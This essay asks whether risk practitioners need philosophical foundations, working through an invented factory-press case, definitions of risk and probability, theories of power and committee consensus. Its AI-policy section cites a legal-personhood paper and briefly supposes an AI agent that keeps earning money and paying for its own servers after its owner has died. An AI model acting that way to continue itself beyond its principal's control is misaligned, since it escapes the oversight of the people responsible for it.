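# Whether risk practitioners need philosophical foundations, and whether pragmatism is naive about power

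## What the dispute is about

Risk work means finding hazards, estimating how likely and how bad they are, deciding which risks are acceptable, controlling the rest and learning from accidents. Engineers, hospital managers, insurers and regulators do this work, mostly using repeatable methods such as checklists, risk matrices and investigation manuals. The dispute is about whether they also need philosophical foundations, meaning basic assumptions about what risk or probability is, what anyone can know, what people owe one another, or what a person is. Many practitioners take the pragmatic view that they can leave such assumptions alone as long as the method works. Their critics answer that every method already contains some of these assumptions, including one about who may decide, and that pragmatism is naive because it overlooks the assumption about who may decide.

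### One machine, five stages

An invented case helps show where the assumptions could come in. In a factory, the operator of a metal press lays a sheet of steel under the die, pushes a pedal and takes out the finished part. Now and then a part jams, and she reaches in to free it. Nobody has lost a finger in the five years since the press arrived. The question is whether the factory should fit a guard, which would cost money and add about a second to each stroke.

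Somebody first has to find the hazard. A supervisor who watches from the aisle for ten minutes will probably see the machine run smoothly, but the operator knows that it jams. Whether anyone asks her depends partly on what managers think a person is. They will question operators if they think of them as people who know the machine, but will observe them instead if they think of them mainly as a source of mistakes.

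Five years without an injury are weak evidence that the press is safe. If it would injure someone once in ten years on average, and injuries came at random, the chance of five years without one would still be about 61 per cent. The factory could therefore act on a danger that does not exist or miss a real one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes how scientists guard mainly against false alarms in scientific work, whereas with a suspected defect in an aircraft engine the priority is to avoid missing a real danger, since delaying a sound aeroplane is better than flying a faulty one. The accident record does not settle which mistake the owner of a press should fear more. That also depends on how much evidence is enough to act on, and arguably on what "risk" means, since the word has several technical definitions.

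Then the factory must decide what is acceptable. The owner and the customers gain from the saved second, but the operator may lose a hand. A calculation that multiplies the probability of an injury by its severity and compares the result with the price of the guard leaves out who gains and who might be hurt. Someone who believes that people owe one another protection from harm would see that omission as the central problem. Critics have often found "hidden" values like these in risk assessments, and some want justice or human rights to be considered openly.

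If the factory decides to act, it can fit the guard, or it can install a feeder so that no hand goes near the die. Safety engineers call the removal of a hazard inherent safety and distinguish it from secondary prevention, which leaves the hazard in place and adds protection. They prefer inherent safety because something unforeseen can always trigger a hazard that still exists. This rule of thumb rests on a belief about the limits of foresight. The same belief makes engineers wary of multiplying small probabilities. Three safety valves that each fail once in a thousand times do not have a one-in-a-billion chance of all failing if a single fire or careless fitter can disable all three.

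The last stage is learning. Before car makers widely introduced air bags around 1990, engineers had tested them in the laboratory on dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured many people, mostly slightly, and engineers could reduce the injuries only by analysing real accidents. If an operator one day loses a finger in the press, the investigators will have to decide how far back to trace the causes. They may stop at the operator, who reached past the guard, or go on to the planner who set the number of parts per shift. Ideas about human beings and their responsibility influence that decision, whether or not the investigators would call them philosophy.

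The factory case shows where a philosophical foundation could enter a decision, but not that the factory needs a philosopher or that a foundation would change the outcome. A manager may fit the guard because the plant next door has one, and still be right.

### Two things called pragmatism

The manager who copies the plant next door is a pragmatist in the everyday sense. He wants to know whether the machine guard works, what it costs and whether the operators will leave it on. He usually doesn't question the goal, which is to make a set number of parts per shift with as few injuries as possible.

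Philosophical pragmatism began in the United States around 1870 with Charles Sanders Peirce and William James, and John Dewey later applied it to education and politics. Peirce proposed that we make an idea clear by working out what practical effects a thing would have if the idea were true, since "our idea of anything is our idea of its sensible effects". To call a thing hard, for example, is to expect that most other substances will not scratch it. By the same rule, to claim that the press is safe should be to say what one expects to happen when a tired operator clears a jam at the end of a night shift. Two people who expect exactly the same events therefore have no real disagreement about whether the press is safe.

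Three features separate this tradition from the everyday attitude. One is fallibilism, the view that any belief may turn out to be wrong, which the pragmatists held without becoming sceptics. Descartes had recommended doubting everything at once and keeping only what was certain. Peirce thought this was pretence, because nobody can doubt at will what he relies on all day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008) recounts that he wanted reasoning to resemble a cable of many slender fibres instead of a chain that fails with its weakest link, and that he trusted methods that correct themselves. In the factory, a fallibilist would fit the guard based on the present evidence and keep looking for signs that this was a mistake.

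For Dewey, inquiry begins when a situation has become unsettled and people no longer know how to go on. Their first task is to find out what the problem is. If the new guard keeps disappearing from the press, asking "How do we make the operators put it back?" assumes that the problem is their conduct. A Deweyan would first find out what happens on the shifts when the guard comes off. The guard may trap scrap, and clearing the scrap may be more dangerous than the original job. Successful inquiry changes the situation as well as people's opinions about it.

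The third feature, that goals are open to revision along with means, matters most here. Wills and Lake, in *The Power of Pragmatism*, a volume on social research, point to the school that Dewey founded in Chicago in 1896. Children there were to learn by practical experiment and, on Dewey's view of knowledge, people set their goals through collective debate. Richard Rorty, who revived pragmatism in the 1970s and 1980s, held that people should judge a new way of describing things by whether it helps them reach their present goals and form better ones. On this view, the number of parts per shift is as open to change as the guard. The everyday pragmatist may also reconsider that number, but nothing in his attitude requires him to.

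James made the two senses easy to confuse by calling the true "the expedient in the way of our thinking", which can sound like permission to believe whatever suits us. He added that he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole, and that a comforting belief counts for little if it clashes with other vital benefits. The belief that the press is safe may comfort everyone in the factory for five years, but it fails James's test if someone then loses a hand.

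### Kinds of power

The word "power" also has more than one meaning. Most of the literature concerns power over others, roughly the ability to make them act against their wishes or interests. Political theorists have gradually widened this idea.

In the narrowest sense, power is the ability to win an open conflict. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise have done. He measured it as the probability that B acts when A intervenes, minus the probability that B acts without A's intervention. In his example, a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so it gives the teacher no power. A threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, which gives the teacher a power of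 0.98 over whether the student reads the book. In a factory, a safety representative might demand that a press be stopped until it has a guard, and the production manager might refuse. If her threat to call an inspector raises the chance of a stoppage from 5 to 80 per cent, she has a power of 0.75 over this decision, and perhaps none over any other.

Dahl's measure works only when somebody acts on an issue. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, argued that researchers who look only at decisions miss how people confine decision-making to "safe" issues by manipulating values, myths, institutions and procedures. In the factory, the safety committee may accept only items linked to a recorded injury. The press has no recorded injuries, so the committee never discusses the guard, and the minutes show no conflict. Bachrach and Baratz also adopted an earlier warning about what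 they called anticipated reactions. If the representative proposes only what she knows the manager will accept, he will adopt all her proposals, and an outsider who counts her successes will greatly overestimate her power.

The idea is hard to apply. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of the two authors, objected that they had failed to distinguish covert control from a general bias in the way things are arranged. The two do differ on the shop floor. A manager who strikes the guard off the agenda has done something a witness could report, while an injury rule that someone wrote years ago for tidiness may have the same effect without anyone intending it.

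Steven Lukes, a political and social theorist, went further and asked whether power can shape what people want. Bachrach and Baratz had imagined an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a soldier who accepts the duty to obey, they said, the sentry has exercised no power, since the two are not in conflict. Following Lukes, one would ask how the soldier came to accept that duty. In a passage that Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013) reproduces, Lukes suggests that the supreme exercise of power may be "to get others to have the desires you want them to have". A workplace example is a factory where bonuses and years of praise for fast hands have taught the operators to despise guards as something for beginners. Management has no need to refuse a guard, because nobody wants one. But the operators may dislike the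 guard for good reasons of their own, such as the trapped scrap, and an observer who attributes their view to manipulation needs evidence beyond his own disagreement with it.

In all these accounts, somebody still gains from the power, even when he hardly notices it. Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, treated power as a process that runs through accepted procedures, categories and ways of speaking. He thought it was productive as well as repressive, since it helps shape the kinds of people we are. Kwantlen Polytechnic University's *Dimensions of power*, a textbook chapter, notes that some writers count this as a fourth dimension after Lukes's three, and that Lukes himself disagrees. A workplace example is an accident form that has a box for "unsafe act" but none for "production target". Investigators learn to look for unsafe acts, and training courses teach operators to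 watch for them in their own work. In time, a careful operator describes her own near miss as a lapse of attention, without anyone having argued her into that view.

The safety researchers Dekker and Nyce (2014), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, draw a similar contrast between power as a possession and power as a process that pervades organisational life. They argue that crew resource management, the training that encourages junior members of a flight crew or surgical team to speak up, treats power as a possession because it tries to hand decision power downwards. Such training might help the operator to stop the press, but it would not by itself change the boxes on the form.

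"Power" can also mean something people gain without anyone else losing. Mary Parker Follett, who studied with William James, contrasted "power-over" with "power-with", a capacity that people create by acting jointly. Operators and fitters gain some power-with when they work together to design a guard that does not trap scrap.

### Three separate claims

With these distinctions in hand, the dispute comes apart into three claims:

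1. Foundations make a difference to practice.
2. Methods contain an account of power.
3. Pragmatism cannot see power.

The safety consultant Robert Long argues that methods derive from philosophies, that every philosophy is tied to an understanding of power, and that pragmatists are naive to separate the two. These three claims are logically independent, so a reader may accept any one of them without the others.

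An engineer may accept the first claim and reject the second if she thinks the choice between two ideas of probability changes the estimate for the press, but finds nothing about authority in the arithmetic. She could also accept the second and reject the first. Suppose the factory's risk assessment form has a line for the supervisor's signature and none for the operator's. The form contains an account of who may decide, but if the two of them always settle matters at the machine and fill in the form afterwards, that account has no effect on what they do. One can also hold the third claim without the second, by regarding a checklist as neutral and complaining that pragmatists never ask who controls it.

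The most important position for the charge of naivety accepts the second claim but not the third. Someone who agrees that the form contains an account of power can still ask, as Peirce would, what follows from it: whose reports get an answer, which hazards remain, and who gets hurt. These are practical consequences, which pragmatists say they study. Wills and Lake report that Rorty even held that Dewey had already reached the point Foucault was still trying to reach. Rorty may have been wrong about Dewey, but his position is consistent, which is enough to show that the second claim does not entail the third.

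A single pragmatist with a good account of power would refute the claim that pragmatists cannot see it. The weaker charge, that they tend not to look for it, would survive but would need evidence about their habits. Whether pragmatists miss power also depends on the kind of pragmatism and the kind of power. An everyday pragmatist can hardly miss a representative and a manager shouting at each other beside the press. He is much more likely to miss the injury rule that keeps the guard off the agenda, because he has taken the factory's goals and procedures as given. A philosophical pragmatist is at least committed to questioning those goals and procedures, but that commitment does not give him a way to notice who put them beyond question.

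## The case for setting foundations aside

A person can think foundations matter a great deal and still leave them out of a decision. People who would never agree on why a machine press needs a guard may agree that it needs one. If they had to settle the reasons first, operators might go on reaching under an unguarded die for years. Much of the evidence for this view comes from committees, one of which had a far harder task than a factory does.

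### Eleven commissioners

In the mid-1970s the US Congress set up a national commission on the ethics of experiments with human subjects. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the other six were non-scientists, including lawyers and theologians. They had to say, for instance, when researchers could use young children or prisoners as subjects. One onlooker reportedly joked that a six-to-five vote would now decide matters of eternal principle, and many expected the members to produce only conflicting opinions.

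In *Equity and Principles* (1982), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the commission's staff, wrote that the commissioners came close to agreement in almost every case, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They disagreed when they asked themselves which principles justified the result. The Catholics then appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. They knew what they agreed about, but they "could not agree why they agreed about it". Toulmin had described the same pattern a year earlier in his essay "The Tyranny of Principles".

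A safety committee could work in the same way. Everyone in the factory may accept that a circular saw needs a guard and a hand stapler does not. Without having to say what makes an injury bad, the committee can then ask whether the press is more like the saw or the stapler in how much force it applies, how often a hand goes near it, and whether the operator has time to pull back.

Toulmin also argued that if principles were the foundation of a moral judgment, people should be at least as sure of the principles as of the judgment. But the commissioners were surer of their shared view on, for example, consent procedures for research with five-year-olds than of any principle behind it. He came to suspect that principles instead connect a moral judgment with a person's religion or general philosophy. If he is right, requiring a committee to state its philosophy before it acts makes it rely on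 something its members are less sure of than their shared judgments.

The commission seems to have relied on something more like a foundation than Toulmin allowed. Jonsen recalls in *The Birth of the Belmont Report* that Congress had also instructed it to identify the ethical principles behind research. The commissioners settled on three, which they set out in the Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the report, told HHS, the US health department, that its purpose was to explain the framework the commission had worked from in its sixteen or so other volumes.

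The order of events somewhat supports Toulmin. Another HHS interview places the commissioners' four-day retreat about halfway through the commission's life, after work on particular groups had begun. A reviewer of *The Abuse of Casuistry*, Toulmin and Albert Jonsen's book on reasoning from cases, described a procedure in which cases came first, then solutions, and only afterwards principles. But people can rely on a principle long before they write it down, so the order proves little.

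The agreement on principles was thin, which seems more telling. The report did not rank its three principles, and Beauchamp thought that in practice justice came a distant third. Toulmin told HHS in 2004 that the commissioners had been too easily satisfied with their formulation and had not thought enough about how to balance one principle against another. They agreed on detailed recommendations and some broad principles, but left open the theories behind those principles and how much weight each should get. This is good evidence that a group can agree without a common foundation. That doesn't make the agreement correct, and Beauchamp himself never liked the report on prisoners.

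### Who was in the room

Perhaps the commissioners agreed because of who they were. *Society's Choices* (1995), an Institute of Medicine volume on ethics bodies, notes that they were chosen for political as well as substantive reasons. Eleven educated professionals may agree about prisoners more easily than a group that included prisoners would.

The philosopher Martin Benjamin raised this problem about another group. In 1988, 33 physicians, bioethicists and medical economists from ten countries met in Appleton, Wisconsin, and wrote guidelines for stopping medical treatment, which they published as a "consensus". In *The Value of Consensus* (1995), Benjamin asked whether they had given the views of patients and nurses the same weight as their own. In the factory, the owner, the engineer and the insurer might quickly agree that a warning sign is enough.

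Benjamin also describes a later US commission, which examined access to health care in the early 1980s and reached agreement by avoiding a theoretical dispute. Its staff wanted to speak of a right to care, but most commissioners did not, so the report spoke of society's obligation to provide it. The critic Ronald Bayer objected that this deprived badly served patients of the language they needed to press their demands. He argued that people without power can claim a right themselves, whereas the language of obligation makes change depend on the powerful recognising what they owe. If Bayer is right, setting the theory aside put those patients at a disadvantage.

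Defenders can answer that this is a reason to invite more people and run the meeting better. Benjamin thinks a consensus carries moral weight if the members have access to all the relevant knowledge and reasonable viewpoints, nobody dominates, and the agreement is informed and unforced. Anyone who still disagrees then has the burden of showing what is wrong with it. He also passes on advice for avoiding groupthink, the habit of valuing unanimity above a realistic look at the alternatives. The chair can ask openly for doubts or appoint someone to argue against the majority.

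Pragmatists can add that philosophy has the same problem with who is included, since somebody also chooses the philosophers. A factory that commissioned a theory of acceptable risk from three professors would still have left out the operator. I think this is a good reply to the claim that foundations would fix a poor choice of participants.

 

The argument is weaker as a defence of doing without foundations altogether, because Benjamin's conditions rest on a small philosophical belief that people owe one another a fair hearing for every reasonable view. A group can share that belief while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

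### Agreement on results

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) gave the commissioners' kind of agreement a name and a general defence. He calls an agreement incompletely theorized when people accept a result, and a modest reason for it, without agreeing on a general theory that accounts for it. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they feel obliged to nature, because species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure plant may yield a medicine.

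Sunstein also applies the term to agreements on abstract principles, which risk workers should treat with caution. Legislators often agree only on wording, such as that a regulation must be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and leave it to an agency to say what that means. Officials who took no part in the bargain then decide how wide the margin is, which gives them a good deal of power. The case for setting foundations aside is much stronger when people agree on a result, such as fitting a guard on this press by Friday.

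His reasons for valuing such agreements apply well to risk work. Safety managers, like judges, have many cases and little time. A theory simple enough to cover a whole field is likely to miss some of the values at stake, while an incomplete one lets people change their minds as they learn new facts. People on the losing side also give up less. A production manager who loses the vote on the guard has to pay for the guard, but he does not have to concede that output matters less than he thought, and he can argue for output again next month.

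Sunstein leaves room for theory, advising people to stay at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case and to go higher only when necessary. He also restricts part of his argument to courts, which lack a democratic mandate. He accepts that legislatures may properly argue about grand ideas, and he credits such ideas with a role in the New Deal and the women's movement. The case for avoiding philosophy is therefore stronger for a safety manager than for a parliament setting a national limit.

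The US Sentencing Commission shows both the attraction and the danger of setting foundations aside. Its seven members could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness, and nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to crime prevention. They gave up on a theory of punishment and based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences. This allowed them to finish the guidelines, but Sunstein admits that they may have built in ignorance, confusion or prejudice. A manager who copies the guard from the plant next door may likewise copy that plant's mistakes.

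The environmental philosopher Bryan Norton turned a similar idea into a prediction, the convergence hypothesis. He expected people who value nature for its own sake and people who value it for human benefit to support largely the same policies, provided that the second group take a broad and long view of human interests. This condition makes the hypothesis untestable if researchers can dismiss everyone who disagrees as short-sighted. A fair test has to measure people's values and time horizons separately from their views on policy, then check whether the values predict the views. It also has to ask about policies that require sacrifices, such as closing a mill to clean up a river, because nearly everyone supports a clean river when they don't have to give anything up for it.

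In safety science, Wallace and Ross defend methodological pluralism, the view that accidents can be studied in more than one way. If operators keep taking the guard off a factory press, one investigator might count jams per shift while another asks the operators why they remove it. If both find that the guard traps scrap, the factory can redesign it without deciding which investigator has the better theory of knowledge.

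### Three people and a guard

The factory could ask a utilitarian, a rights theorist and a precautionary thinker about the press. In this hypothetical case, the press injures someone on average once in ten years without a guard, once in a hundred years with a guard, and once in a thousand years with an automatic feeder. The guard costs $8,000 a year, including lost time, and the feeder costs $12,000 a year more than the guard.

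The utilitarian wants the greatest total benefit and values the harm of an injury at $300,000. She wants the guard because it would cut the expected harm from $30,000 a year to $3,000, saving $27,000 for $8,000. The rights theorist wants it regardless of the calculation, because he thinks nobody may risk the operator's hand for a faster stroke. The precautionary thinker points out that five years without an injury prove little, and that the owner should act before someone gets hurt. All three could quickly agree to recommend the guard.

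They part over the injury that the guard still allows once in a hundred years. For the utilitarian, the feeder would save another $2,700 at a cost of $12,000, so she stops at the guard. The rights theorist asks whether the operator knows about the remaining risk and could refuse it without losing her job. If she couldn't, a low number does not satisfy him. The precautionary thinker doubts the number itself, since nobody has watched this guard at the end of a night shift, and wants the feeder until the owner can show that the guard holds. (Whether a figure like "once in a hundred years" describes the press or somebody's opinion of it is a dispute of its own.)

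They also disagree about compensation. The utilitarian favours paying an injured operator if the money does more good in her hands than elsewhere, or if having to pay gives the owner a reason to take care. The rights theorist thinks the owner owes her the money even if nobody was careless, because she carried the risk for other people's profit. The precautionary thinker may want the owner to set money aside in advance, so that the operator doesn't have to prove what went wrong.

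A defender of incomplete theories could reply that the three can fit the guard now, insure the operator whoever is at fault, and look at the feeder again in a year. That would probably be a sensible plan, though partly a compromise. Benjamin separates the two using Britain's Warnock Committee, most of whose members recommended allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. People on both sides got some of what they wanted and could keep a personal view at odds with the recommendation. A compromise also depends on what each side can do without one, and in the factory the owner can keep running the press while the talks go on.

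### Cases nobody foresaw

The three advisers agreed about the guard and then disagreed about the next question, which suggests that agreement on past cases may not settle a new one. Benjamin describes a hospital ethics committee that had to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse them on religious grounds. The committee could not agree about pregnant patients. Some members thought these women had the same right to refuse as anyone else, while some physicians saw the fetus as a second patient. After two years the committee gave up on a policy, described the competing principles, and left the decision to the patient and the clinician.

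Toulmin's history of Roman law contains a related warning. For about three centuries, Rome's priestly judges decided disputes without citing rules or even giving reasons. This worked, he says, because Rome was small, its people shared ideas of fairness, and they trusted the judges. Rules became necessary as the city grew, because junior judges who lacked that trust took over some cases and Rome acquired foreign subjects with their own customs. Toulmin concedes that modern industrial societies resemble the empire more than the small town. An experienced fitter may be able to judge a press by eye for colleagues who have known him for twenty years, but a company with forty factories will want written rules.

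Defenders can say that theories handle surprises no better than comparing cases does. Benjamin observes that some medical advances are so new that neither people's world views nor abstract principles give firm guidance. In his 2004 interview, Toulmin said that nobody on the commission had foreseen stem cell research. He saw no need to change the three principles, but thought that people could hardly predict how the principles would apply. On this view, one compares a new case with old ones and turns to a more general idea only if the comparison fails.

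That answer is reasonable when finding out late about a disagreement does little harm. If a safety committee disagrees about a new kind of press, for example, the factory can leave the press switched off for a week. But the answer works poorly when a hazard leaves no time for another meeting.

### The truce in AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest this kind of truce between artificial intelligence researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more capable future systems. The two groups would cooperate on selected policies under an incompletely theorized agreement if two conditions hold. The disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody can expect to resolve it soon or because people lack the time and capacity to reason it through. There must also be an urgent need to deal with a shared practical problem.

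The conditions are also useful outside AI. The dispute between utilitarians and rights theorists easily meets the first condition, but a dispute over whether the guard traps scrap does not, because someone can go and look. A manager who applied the conditions honestly would not call a question philosophical when an afternoon on the shop floor would answer it.

Some of their proposals show how the truce might work. Both groups could support rules against AI-made disinformation, since a society that cannot tell what is true will handle present and future dangers badly. Both could also back more caution in publishing research that criminals might misuse.

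The historical cases in the paper give the idea limited support. Stix and Maas say that a public feud in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley helped divide the nanotechnology community, which arguably missed a chance to promote responsible development. In 1975, biotechnologists met at Asilomar in California and set common standards for work with recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists have spliced together. Opponents of anti-ballistic missile systems also maintained a strong consensus on policy and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty. These cases suggest that united experts have more influence than divided ones, but they do not show that the experts set aside deep theoretical differences. The missile experts even seem to have shared a theory, since they spread a new understanding of how nuclear deterrence works. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Stix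 and Maas mention only in passing, seems to fit the idea better.

Stix and Maas acknowledge several drawbacks. An agreement that leaves out the reasons for it may break suddenly when AI changes, and nobody will have specified where it stops applying. It may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. If the parties are careless, they may agree only that developers should be "responsible", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas also admit that proposing a truce assumes that the problem is urgent and the theoretical questions intractable, and others may dispute both judgments.

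Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They want to sidestep the long philosophical debate over whether a machine could be conscious or rational enough to count as a person. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign piece by piece, wherever this solves a problem.

Their main precedent is maritime law. The owner of a ship that causes damage may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. A court might likewise seize the funds of an AI agent that keeps earning money and paying for its servers after its owner has died. Their other precedent is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle.

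The ship supports them well, because the law on ships needs only something a court can seize. The river is more awkward because the law recognises it as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people, which is a substantial claim about what the river is. One legal tradition could accept the new status because of that claim, and the other because it improved how the river was managed. This looks like Sunstein's kind of agreement, in which each side keeps its deepest beliefs.

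Leibo and colleagues ask for more than that. They deny that there is any fact about personhood to discover, and someone who thinks consciousness matters morally cannot accept this as a neutral way to set the dispute aside. Their own test, taken from William James, is whether a distinction makes a practical difference. If an AI system could suffer, that would surely make a difference to how people should treat it.

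All these proposals assume that people can safely leave their deepest differences alone. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026, revised from a December 2025 version) offers some evidence on where disagreement about AI lies. The study analysed 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which many AI experts have appeared. Language models broke each guest's argument into premises about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The study then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for the points where one side's reasoning contradicted the other's. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

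In the debate over whether AI threatens human existence, about 40 per cent of the basic disagreements concerned causal claims, about 26 per cent concerned forecasts, and 11 per cent concerned values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on how gradually powerful AI will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures. In the debate over jobs, forecasts and causes together made up about 86 per cent of the disagreements. About a third of the disagreements over AI companions concerned values, but that debate was small, and the excess over the share expected from the guests' arguments was not statistically significant.

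Podcast guests are a narrow sample, and people often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer more than 40 per cent of the value premises, so they may have missed some conflicts. Still, the result supports those who want to proceed without settling ethics first, since these speakers do not seem to disagree mainly about ethics. But the kind of disagreement it found also makes practical agreement harder to reach. Toulmin's commissioners agreed on what to do and differed on the reasons, whereas LeCun and Yampolskiy share a basic value and disagree about what will happen. A committee can choose a safety measure without settling on a moral theory, but it can hardly do so without some view of the measure's effects.

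One pair of guests in the study has a disagreement similar to the one in the factory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help, and more evidence could reduce those disagreements. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action on behalf of the people it harms, the same question that divided the three advisers after they agreed on the guard.

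## The case that foundations change the result

The utilitarian adviser multiplied the probability of an injury by its cost to put the harm from the unguarded press at $30,000 a year. In doing so, she chose one of several definitions of risk. Some specialists think people often make such choices without noticing and make bad decisions as a result. They include Terje Aven, a professor at the University of Stavanger in Norway, the engineer Enrico Zio, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, and working groups of the Society for Risk Analysis, an international professional body.

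In *Foundational Issues in Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, Aven and Zio (2014) called for a renewed scientific foundation for the field and proposed that the Society create a group to work on it. A group of eleven experts later drew up a list of principles, published in *Risk Analysis* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2018). In it, they describe the state of the field's basic concepts as chaotic and say that the confusion hampers effective risk management. They give no example of a decision that went wrong because of it, so the case has to rest on examples from elsewhere.

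### Three definitions of risk

The adviser's multiplication gives expected harm, the definition of risk that engineers know best. If several things can go wrong, an analyst calculates the product for each and adds them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this use of the word "risk" to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power, and notes that some risk analysts now accept no other. The definition is attractive because it produces a single number, which a manager can compare with the price of a guard.

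Two American consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought a single number was too little. They proposed that a risk analysis should answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* then has a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

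Suppose one press pinches a finger ten times a year, at $3,000 a time, and another severs a hand once in ten years, at $300,000. The expected harm is $30,000 a year for both, but their lists of scenarios are very different. Kaplan and Garrick also ordered the scenarios by severity and added up the probabilities from the worst one downwards, which gives a curve of how likely the damage is to reach any given level. The first press's curve ends at a pinched finger, while the second's extends to a lost hand. *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2015) describes these triplets as the keystone of probabilistic risk assessment in several fields.

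A third definition treats risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, uses the example of an offshore platform, where gas may leak or a well may blow out, and nobody knows which will happen or whom it will hurt. To describe that risk, an analyst states some consequences, a measure of uncertainty (usually a probability), and the background knowledge that supports both.

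The knowledge is the important addition. Two engineers assessing different guarded presses may both estimate an injury once in a hundred years, the first from the records of forty similar presses and the second from the manufacturer's brochure. Kaplan and Garrick partly address this difference in the fuller version of their definition, where the analyst replaces each single probability with a spread of possible frequencies. The second engineer should draw a wide one. Aven also wants a judgment of how strong the knowledge is: whether the assumptions are justified, how much relevant data there is, whether experts agree, and how well they understand what they are studying. A manager who saw both reports might reasonably buy the first press and ask for tests on the second.

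Aven would like expected loss dropped as a general concept of risk because he thinks it often misleads decision-makers. But he also describes how a committee of the Society accepted that agreement on one set of definitions was unrealistic and published a glossary with seven verbal definitions of risk, which he thinks express basically the same idea. If he is right, it matters little which of the seven a factory prints in its manual. The measure of risk that the factory uses can still change a decision. Opponents of foundations would recognise the committee's approach, since its members could endorse the same glossary without choosing between the definitions.

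### A sensor that has never failed

People also disagree about what probability means. Frequentists define the probability of an event as the fraction of times it would occur if the same situation were repeated endlessly. Subjectivists define it as a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. Kaplan and Garrick remarked that people had argued about this for at least 200 years, and suggested that both sides were right, but about different things. They used "frequency" for the fraction and "probability" for the degree of belief.

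Kaplan and Garrick gave degrees of belief a common scale by imagining a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone about to draw one blindfolded has a certain confidence that its number will be 632 or lower, and they called that confidence a probability of 0.632. People can use the same scale for events that happen only once.

Suppose the factory wants to fit the press with a sensor that stops the die whenever a hand crosses a beam. Under company policy, such a device may fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to work). The supplier has tested the sensor 1,000 times without a failure. Does the sensor meet the limit?

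One engineer divides failures by trials. The observed frequency is 0/1,000, or zero, so the sensor passes.

A second engineer, a Bayesian, starts with a degree of belief about the failure frequency and revises it using the test results. She begins with a uniform prior, which treats every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the mean of her revised belief is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Here that is 1/1,002, or about 0.000998, so the sensor narrowly passes.

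A third engineer asks how high the sensor's failure rate could plausibly be, given that it passed every test. If it fails with frequency *p*, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. The bound is three times the limit, so the sensor does not pass.

The choice also determines how much testing the supplier has to pay for.

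| Figure compared with the limit of 0.001 | Value after 1,000 clean trials | Verdict | Clean trials needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | Pass | 1 |
| Bayesian mean, uniform prior | 0.000998 | Pass | 998 |
| 95 per cent upper bound | about 0.003 | Fail | 2,995 |

The verdict changes mainly because one figure is an average and the other allows for bad luck in the tests, rather than because of the philosophy of probability. The Bayesian can calculate a 95 per cent upper limit from her revised beliefs, and it is also about 0.003. If she and the third engineer both report their upper limits, they both reject the sensor. Someone who wants the fewest injuries over thousands of sensors has a reason to use the average, whereas a buyer who fears being badly wrong about this model will want the upper limit.

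Bayesians and frequentists still differ over what they may say. A Bayesian can report a probability of about 63 per cent that the sensor meets the limit, meaning he is roughly as confident of this as of drawing a coupon numbered 633 or lower from the basket. A strict frequentist cannot, because on his view the sensor either meets the limit or doesn't. A production manager may find the Bayesian's statement far more useful than a confidence bound, and 63 per cent might well make him hesitate to rely on a figure that had just passed.

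To make that statement, the Bayesian needs a prior. Her uniform prior implies that, before the tests, she expected the sensor to fail half the time, which nobody would believe of a safety device on the market. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to use experience with similar equipment. If the supplier's previous model failed 3 times in 1,000 trials and she counts that record in full, her mean rises to 4/2,002, about twice the limit, and the sensor no longer meets it. Someone would have to inspect the insides of both models to judge whether they are similar enough for the old record to count, because no theory of probability can settle that.

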